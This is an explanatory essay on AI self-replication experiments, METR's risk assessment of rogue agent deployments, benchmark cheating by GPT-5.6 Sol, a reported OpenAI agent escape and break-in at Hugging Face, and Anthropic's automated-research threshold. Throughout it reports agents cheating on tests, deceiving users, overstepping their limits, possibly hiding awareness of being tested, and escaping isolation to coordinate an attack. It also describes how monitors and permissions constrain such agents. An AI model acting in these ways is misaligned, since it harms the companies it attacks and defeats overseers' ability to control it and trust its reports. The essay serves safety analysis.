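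Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which managed no working copies in 47 runs, both came out in mid-2025, around the time that AISI's best models were passing 60% on its separate tasks. AISI doesn't name those models and its tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, 60% would have been far too high as a forecast of whole-chain success for these two models. A year later, it might have been too low. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the final step stopped being a serious obstacle and the overall rate rose from 16% to 81%, so a rule-out that depends on one weak step can stop holding after a single model release.

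Qwen3.5 122B lost the most runs at a handover, when the agent that had broken in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying and pass on what it needed. Of the 30 runs that gained full control of the target, only 15 got the second agent started, and only 12 of those 15 found the model's files. A component test that begins with the copying agent already in place would miss the failures to start it. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers timing out or agents running out of context (the amount of text a model can work with at once), "rather than capability limits". That seems too generous, because replicating requires a system to manage a long task within a limited memory, though a better scaffold might well fix the problem.

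### How much of the chain the experiment covered

An end-to-end test covers only the steps between the start and end points that the researchers choose. Palisade's test covers replicating onto compute thoroughly but obtaining resources only weakly, because the researchers told the agent which machine to break into. The weights were already on the starting machine, the agents did not have to earn money, and nobody tried to remove the agents.

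The deliberately weak targets also had none of the defences a company would normally have. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in The Guardian and then in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He considered the research valuable but expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree about the limits. They think the main bottleneck outside the test environment would probably be finding vulnerable machines with the powerful processors these models need, which they did not test.

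The researchers tested whether copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6 27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one initial prompt and did not intervene again. This demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. In more controlled trials with Qwen3.5 122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The researchers restarted the process from a saved state each time.

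These success rates also affect how long an agent needs to persist on a machine. A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Making one copy takes an average of about 17 attempts at a 6% success rate and just over three at 33%. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long and there are always more targets, the less reliable agent would need to keep its machine for roughly 8 to 17 hours and the more reliable one for two or three. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be more than enough time for either agent. But that figure describes ordinary intrusions, and repeated transfers of weights would probably attract attention sooner. An agent that copies itself more reliably therefore needs less persistence, and testing the two domains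 separately would not reveal this.

A result like Palisade's would no longer by itself trigger stronger safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies whose closed models Palisade tested. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

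### Spreading without powerful machines

Two later studies are relevant to the shortage of suitable computers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between machines) that used an open-weight model to adapt its approach to each target. It spread across a test network of Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices. Compromised machines either ran the model or helped the worm spread further, so not every machine had to be powerful, and the attacker paid nothing extra for each new infection. The worm didn't need a cloud provider account, which again suggests that failing an identity check is weak evidence that a model can't replicate.

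In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic looked at cheap devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger systems could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests.

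Requiring one system to meet every condition matters here because the models that could complete the sequence are too big for a television box, and the models small enough to fit could not reliably complete it. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the larger ones' current level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small replicators that carry their own weights could be possible soon after. They estimate that such replicators might take days to double in number but would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off.

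Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* correctly reported that Anthropic had not demonstrated an autonomous system spreading across real household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, explained that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests, but then reported that small models "would be able to autonomously replicate by the end of 2026" if they kept improving at their historical rate. Zhou and Freeman forecast only that small models would by then match what GLM-5.2 could already do in the simplified tests.

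## Means, motive and opportunity: METR's assessment of rogue AI agents

Tests of self-replication usually instruct the agent to replicate, so they measure its ability but not whether it would try without instructions or whether anyone would stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers both questions for the agents that AI companies use internally.

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. For the risk report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the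 models' raw reasoning, and told it how they use and monitor agents. The findings cover 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published them in May.

METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent assigned to fix some code might use an employee's account to start another machine, then run more agents there on work that nobody requested.

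### Evidence for each condition

METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). It assessed all three because each can be missing while the others are present. A skilled agent with wide access may never do anything its user didn't want. An agent that often breaks rules may lack the skill to set up a machine, and a skilled rule-breaker achieves little if a monitor stops it immediately. An agent can be capable of starting a rogue deployment without having a motive, but METR was estimating risk, and the risk from agents acting on their own depends on whether they would try.

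To assess means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

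The agents did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a non-profit that gives career advice, describes several of these failures. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance when they had to tell good plans for avoiding detection from bad ones. Agents that tried to hide their actions gave incoherent justifications, or drew attention to themselves while checking their own sabotage. In a test of a different kind of judgement, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. METR's explanation is that agents are strong when they can make many small attempts and get quick feedback on each. Hiding from an investigator doesn't allow this, because one failed attempt can end the whole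 effort.

The evidence on motive includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR rated incidents on separate scales for how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and what it did to avoid detection. On one hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, it was told to use an older OpenAI model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, and it used a free model it found online instead.

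80,000 Hours thinks the most likely reason for a rogue deployment in 2026 is that an agent runs short of computing power and takes more to finish its job. METR's evidence fits this well. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that agents have a motive to borrow a machine than to run a lasting independent operation. They don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because nobody knows how many tasks produced the 44 incidents, and the 80% figure comes from a task that METR had made very hard. Companies report much less cheating in their own documents.

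METR assessed companies as well as individual models, because opportunity depends on both. Many agents can do whatever the employee running them can do, often without asking first. At Anthropic and OpenAI, however, two people have to approve access to model weights. The most advanced models also needed to reason in words to solve hard problems, and monitors can read that reasoning. METR checked that models needed written reasoning by measuring how they performed on four benchmarks without it. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though they varied in quality and had weaknesses. METR researcher David Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misaligned agent within a few days, or weeks at most.

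### Enough to start, not enough to last

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

What an agent must be able to do depends on its goal. To start a small deployment, it has to take roughly as much computing power as its user could, set up machines and escape casual notice. To keep a large one going, it also has to work out what is monitoring it, keep its passwords valid, maintain backup copies and communicate with them discreetly. If somebody investigates, the cloud logs, billing records and transcripts all have to be consistent with an innocent explanation. An agent that manages most of this but fails at the rest will still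 lose the deployment. METR could therefore rule out a robust deployment solely because agents' means were too weak, without settling the harder question of what they might attempt.

METR gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how likely "plausibly" means. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three held would be about 34%. The real figure may be higher, because training that rewards an agent for finishing hard tasks by any available means could make it both more skilled and more willing to cheat.

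An outsider would also struggle to confirm that any one system met all three conditions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it let them redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. A company could also have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced some of its decisions.

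### Summaries of the report

The introduction to the 80,000 Hours episode leaves out "plausibly". In this version, models already meet all three conditions for a minimal rogue deployment, which they would use to pursue "their own independent goals". The evidence for such goals is thin, since in most of the examples the agent was trying to complete, or appear to complete, an assigned task. The presenter, Rob Wiblin, is more careful later in the episode, when he calls the conclusion narrow and says that a model "might" manage a small deployment if it inherits enough permissions and finds a gap in the monitoring.

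Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) opens by suggesting that we can expect AI going rogue "to become the norm". Most of its examples, which involve cheating and covering up, are evidence of motive. Near the end, the article quotes at length the finding that agents could not withstand an investigation. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter, also has an alarming title but states that METR does not claim current agents could take over.

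METR's own progress report also shortens the finding, describing agents as plausibly having "the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment but leaving out opportunity. This makes the result sound like a fact about the models alone, when it also depended on the permissions and safeguards at four companies in early 2026. Still, all four summaries kept the caveat about robustness, whereas much of the coverage of the Fudan paper had left out how the researchers helped the models.

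### The task time horizon

Before 2026, METR's judgements about dangerous autonomy relied mainly on means, and its main measure of means was the task time horizon. METR takes a set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and has an AI agent attempt them. It then fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running. An agent with a two-hour horizon might spend only ten minutes on a task that would take a person two hours, whether it succeeds or fails.

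In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The 80% horizon was only about 30 minutes. This gap matters for anything that requires many successes in a row. If a rogue operation consisted of ten separate half-hour tasks, and the agent had an 80% chance of completing each with no retries, it would complete all ten about 11% of the time.

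The time horizon is evidence about means only. The evaluator assigns the tasks, so success doesn't show that an agent would attempt anything similar unasked. The evaluator also supplies the computer and the permissions, so the score doesn't show what would happen on a company network with people watching. Even as a measure of means, it covers the areas where agents are strongest. METR noted in 2025 that agents which could solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. It therefore treated the benchmark as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in messier conditions. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark implies, and that the gap is growing.

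### Ruling out rogue replication in 2025

In August 2025, METR used time horizons to assess GPT-5 for "rogue replication", the ability of AI systems to acquire the resources they need to operate independently of people, maintain those resources and evade shutdown. This broad definition also requires several abilities at once, and it overlaps with much of what RepliBench tests separately. METR judged that neither GPT-5 nor modest further development of similar models was likely to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication.

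GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR didn't rely on that number alone, since a model might deliberately underperform. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that this was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

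METR extended the argument in its November evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It first checked that the new model fitted the existing trend. It then projected the trend six months ahead using pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have had equally capable models for some time before the release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. It considered that still too low for rogue replication, because an agent hiding from the police and fraud investigators would have to be reliable at far more complex operations.

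METR ruled out the combination of abilities by arguing that agents would lack the general competence that acquiring, maintaining and defending resources all require. It did not test each ability separately. The argument holds if an agent's time horizon limits what it can do in the world and progress stays on trend. METR said it could not exclude a break in the trend. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified, including that OpenAI had shared with METR any technique it knew would drastically improve performance.

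### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trouble with cheating

By June 2026, METR's time-horizon measurement had become unreliable. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

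| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The middle interval extends to nearly six years of full-time work. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The test also had too few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

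METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so it believed the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR also thought that limited capability was doing more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved. The judgement seems reasonable, but it relied on means, which METR could no longer measure well.

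METR took the model's fairly open cheating as a reassuring sign, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and would probably have detected worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This makes evidence about motive hard to use. Frequent cheating shows that a model will break rules, but a clean record could mean either that it won't or that it breaks them unnoticed. METR says telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which pre-release testing doesn't provide.

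Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a finding by Apollo Research, another AI safety group, that may weaken the reassurance. GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without writing this down. METR had found that the same model was substantially aware of being tested, so the first explanation is not the obvious one.

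### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated environment during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. According to Business Standard, the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack over several days, which hundreds of them eventually joined. The Decoder reported that OpenAI initially said the agents were trying to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

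The incident is hard to fit into METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running, so the deployment was authorised even though the escape and the attack were not. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Senator Josh Hawley has alleged that OpenAI also learned of "rogue behavior" and let the agents keep working for weeks before the attack.

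The agents showed that they had the means to break into another company, and the failure of their isolation gave them the opportunity. Their apparent aim matches the kind of motive METR had described in May, which was overstepping limits to do well at a task. Their operation was also larger than the "small" deployments METR had considered plausible in March. But METR's negative finding was about surviving an investigation or a determined shutdown, and the press accounts describe neither. The attack therefore does not show that the March assessment was wrong, though it does show that agents can do large-scale damage without being able to survive once people act against them.

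Whether this was a "loss of control" depends on the definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed existing definitions, found no consensus and proposed judging events on two criteria. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

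- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is based on the level of economic damage the US government uses to identify national-level events. A break-in at one company would have to be extraordinarily expensive to reach that level, so the Hugging Face attack looks like a serious deviation in terms of severity.

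Persistence is harder to judge because it depends on how hard the harm is to interrupt, not how long it lasts. If an attack lasts for days but nobody tries to interrupt it for most of that time, its length is better evidence about supervision than about the agents. To assess persistence, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI first tried to stop the agents and what happened next. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both criteria when they plotted 12 scenarios from the literature. That proxy could be badly misleading for a quiet rogue deployment, which might have very little economic impact but be extremely difficult to remove.

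Legislators have proposed a much looser definition. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives proposed days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the government intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, this means that a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies, and so would many of the incidents in METR's report. A loose definition makes some sense for a law meant to allow early intervention, but people who hear that officials have declared a loss of control may imagine something that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control could make the public sceptical of real cases. They worry just as much that people will miss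 early warning signs without a usable definition.

After the attack, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants answered include which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question is about motive and can't be answered from the damage done in a single incident.

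### Rule-outs that expire

Concluding that a threshold has not been crossed because one condition is missing can give false comfort if AI systems are likely to meet that condition within months. METR itself expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", and Secure AI Now quotes METR's warning that means, motive and opportunity "could all significantly increase". The assessment was already two months old when METR published it.

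The time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes from the 2025 evaluations would have to double about 2.9 times to reach 20 hours. That would take about 20 months if it doubled every seven months, METR's longer-term estimate, but less than 12 months if it doubled every four. Starting from the top of the confidence interval, it would take about seven months at the faster rate. Twenty hours was the limit of what METR's argument covered, not a level at which METR expected rogue replication to become possible, so a model beyond it would need a new assessment.

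Ruling out a risk from one company's models doesn't rule it out for other companies' models. METR's worst-case projection of a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 was for OpenAI's models. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to score above 16 hours, a range in which METR considers its measurements unreliable. This doesn't refute the projection about OpenAI, but an agent replicating across the internet would be just as dangerous whichever company had made it.

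If Naam is right that real-world ability lags far behind the benchmarks, rule-outs based on time horizons may remain true for longer than METR assumed. METR's later work suggests caution about relying on this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that these capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The same month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

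A rule-out is still useful if it specifies the missing condition and how long the finding should last, because evaluators then know what to watch and when to test again. METR limited its November 2025 projection to six months, and it ran a second risk assessment from August to October 2026. A rule-out gives false comfort when people keep repeating it after its period has ended or after a new model has changed the evidence.

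It is harder to decide what to rely on once agents have the means. An apparent lack of motive is a poor substitute for a lack of means if a clean record may only show that a model has learned to hide its misconduct. Stix and colleagues argue that even solving alignment would not be enough, because systems could still malfunction in other ways. They recommend limiting what a system can access and what it has permission to do, which in METR's terms means denying it the opportunity. A company can tighten permissions without waiting for a scientific advance, but it has to keep them tight while its staff want agents to do more. Monitoring will also get harder as agents do more work. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents already act too fast and too often for detailed human supervision in many cases, so companies use AI systems to monitor other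 AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

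## When AI counts as doing AI research on its own

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up development enough, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than a company can test for them, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set a threshold for this speedup. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a safety document stating that its newest model did not meet the company's threshold. The next day, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

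### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. Version 2.0, from October 2024, had one threshold for AI research, which a model could cross by meeting either of two conditions. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or it could dramatically accelerate the growth of "effective" training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic split these conditions into separate levels in March 2025, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), and the researcher condition became AI R&D-4.

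The words "fully automate" make the researcher level much more demanding than it seems. A junior researcher writes code and runs experiments, but also notices when a result looks wrong and knows when to ask for help. A model that did everything except notice bad results would not reach the level, even if it saved the company a lot of work.

Anthropic set the acceleration level at a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in a single year. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the level equals about two years of growth at that rate (35 × 35). A projected increase counted as well as an observed one, so even in this early version a forecast could be enough to reach the level.

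By February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the researcher level, but it conceded that confidently ruling out that level was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Reaching the level would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached that level.

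Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the levels it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. The new research threshold was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities.

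The clarification makes the threshold harder to reach because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Suppose the rate of progress grows with the square root of research labour when computing power stays fixed. Doubling every researcher's productivity would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress would require quadrupling their productivity. The square root is an illustrative assumption, but progress is likely to speed up less than productivity wherever experiments compete for the same chips.

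### Twice as fast, for long enough, because of AI

In 2026, Anthropic applied the threshold with three conditions: progress had to be at least twice as fast as before, the speed-up had to last, and AI had to be the cause. A company can meet any two of these without the third.

A company's models might normally gain 10 points a year on a capabilities index. If the company buys far more computing power and its models gain 20 points a year for two years, the doubling lasts, but AI did not cause it. If its staff start using a new AI system and progress runs at 20 points a year for three months before falling back to 10, AI caused the doubling, but it did not last. If AI tools raise the pace to 15 points a year and keep it there, AI caused a lasting speed-up, but it is less than a doubling.

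Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because a speed-up usually has several causes. Suppose the imaginary company's pace rises from 10 to 20 points a year, with 6 of the extra points due to AI and 4 due to new staff. Progress has doubled and AI is the main reason, but AI alone would have raised the pace only to 16. The company has crossed the threshold if AI has to account for only most of the doubling, but not if it has to account for all of it. The phrase "AI doubling the rate of progress" suggests AI must account for all of it, though people who discuss the threshold often seem to have the weaker requirement in mind.

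### What Anthropic and METR measured

In its first risk report under version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. That May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size, framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, a serious omission because the new threshold was about acceleration.

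Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated research threshold first among its changes to the policy. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

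*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model in September. The true figure could still be two, so this lower bound alone could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic did not claim at that point that it had been. According to Zinner, an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing still said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

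The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to data on training and computing power. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale.

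| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 |
| One leading indicator in the private report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same index across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
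| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a jump when the Mythos models appeared. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check the size of the speed-up.

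Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations that METR considered for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's measurement covers about a year, which is a reasonable length of time for judging whether the speed-up lasted. But METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of it now. The measurement therefore doesn't establish a full year of AI-driven doubling, and the AI-driven part of the speed-up may be only months old.

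METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast, which is well inside METR's range but above its central estimate.

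The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while version 3 of the policy referred to AI progress between 2018 and 2024. If progress was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than in earlier years, METR's method understates the speed-up relative to the policy's baseline. But METR also gives reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, which would make the recent improvement look too large.

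Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a real concern, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged.

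Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already interpreted the report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the threshold had been crossed. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading. The company is arguably the more natural thing to assess for a threshold about the pace of progress, since pace is a property of a series of models and of the people and computers that produce them.

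Anthropic forecast in its announcement that the conditions will hold. The announcement does not establish that AI has already doubled the company's rate of progress for a sustained period. A forecast may be the right basis for introducing safeguards early, but a report that "Claude has met the threshold for automated research" would be wrong about both the subject and the evidence.

### The 80% and the 26%

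Two other Anthropic figures don't show that AI has crossed the threshold, though people often cite them as if they did. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

This share is evidence that AI is doing a lot of the work, which bears on the condition about cause, but it does not measure how much faster the company is moving. Suppose engineers used to write 100 units of code a month. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, total output has risen fivefold. If they now write 20 and Claude writes 80, total output has not changed. Claude's share is 80% in both cases. Even a fivefold increase would be weak evidence of faster research if much of the new code is for products or would not have been worth writing by hand.

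The other figure comes from a September 2026 post in which Anthropic proposed ways to measure the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This figure is closer to the old researcher level than the code share is, because it covers research work and measures who is in charge of it. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the other 74% is further from full automation. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, so errors in how Claude judges research could distort the index.

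The 26% doesn't measure speed either, but it can give a rough sense of scale. If Claude completely took over 26% of researchers' hours, and human time were the only limit on progress, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1 divided by 0.74). METR's estimate of the speed-up is larger, and Anthropic staff told METR that most of the gain comes from AI assisting people rather than working autonomously. A company could therefore meet the current threshold while its models lead very little research, or have its models lead a lot of research without doubling its pace.

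Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher still. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

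There is also good reason to doubt such estimates in general. In an earlier system card, heavy users reported a median twofold gain and an average above threefold. In a LessWrong exchange that wunan started in early 2026, one participant doubted those numbers because of a 2025 METR trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown probably no longer applies. But the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, so a poll is a poor way to decide between a speed-up of 1.7 and one of 2.

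### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities.

Each qualification removes part of what a researcher does. In a well-defined task, someone has already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. With human direction, a person can notice when the work isn't making progress. A few days is short for a research project, in which a wrong choice in the first week may not become apparent for months.

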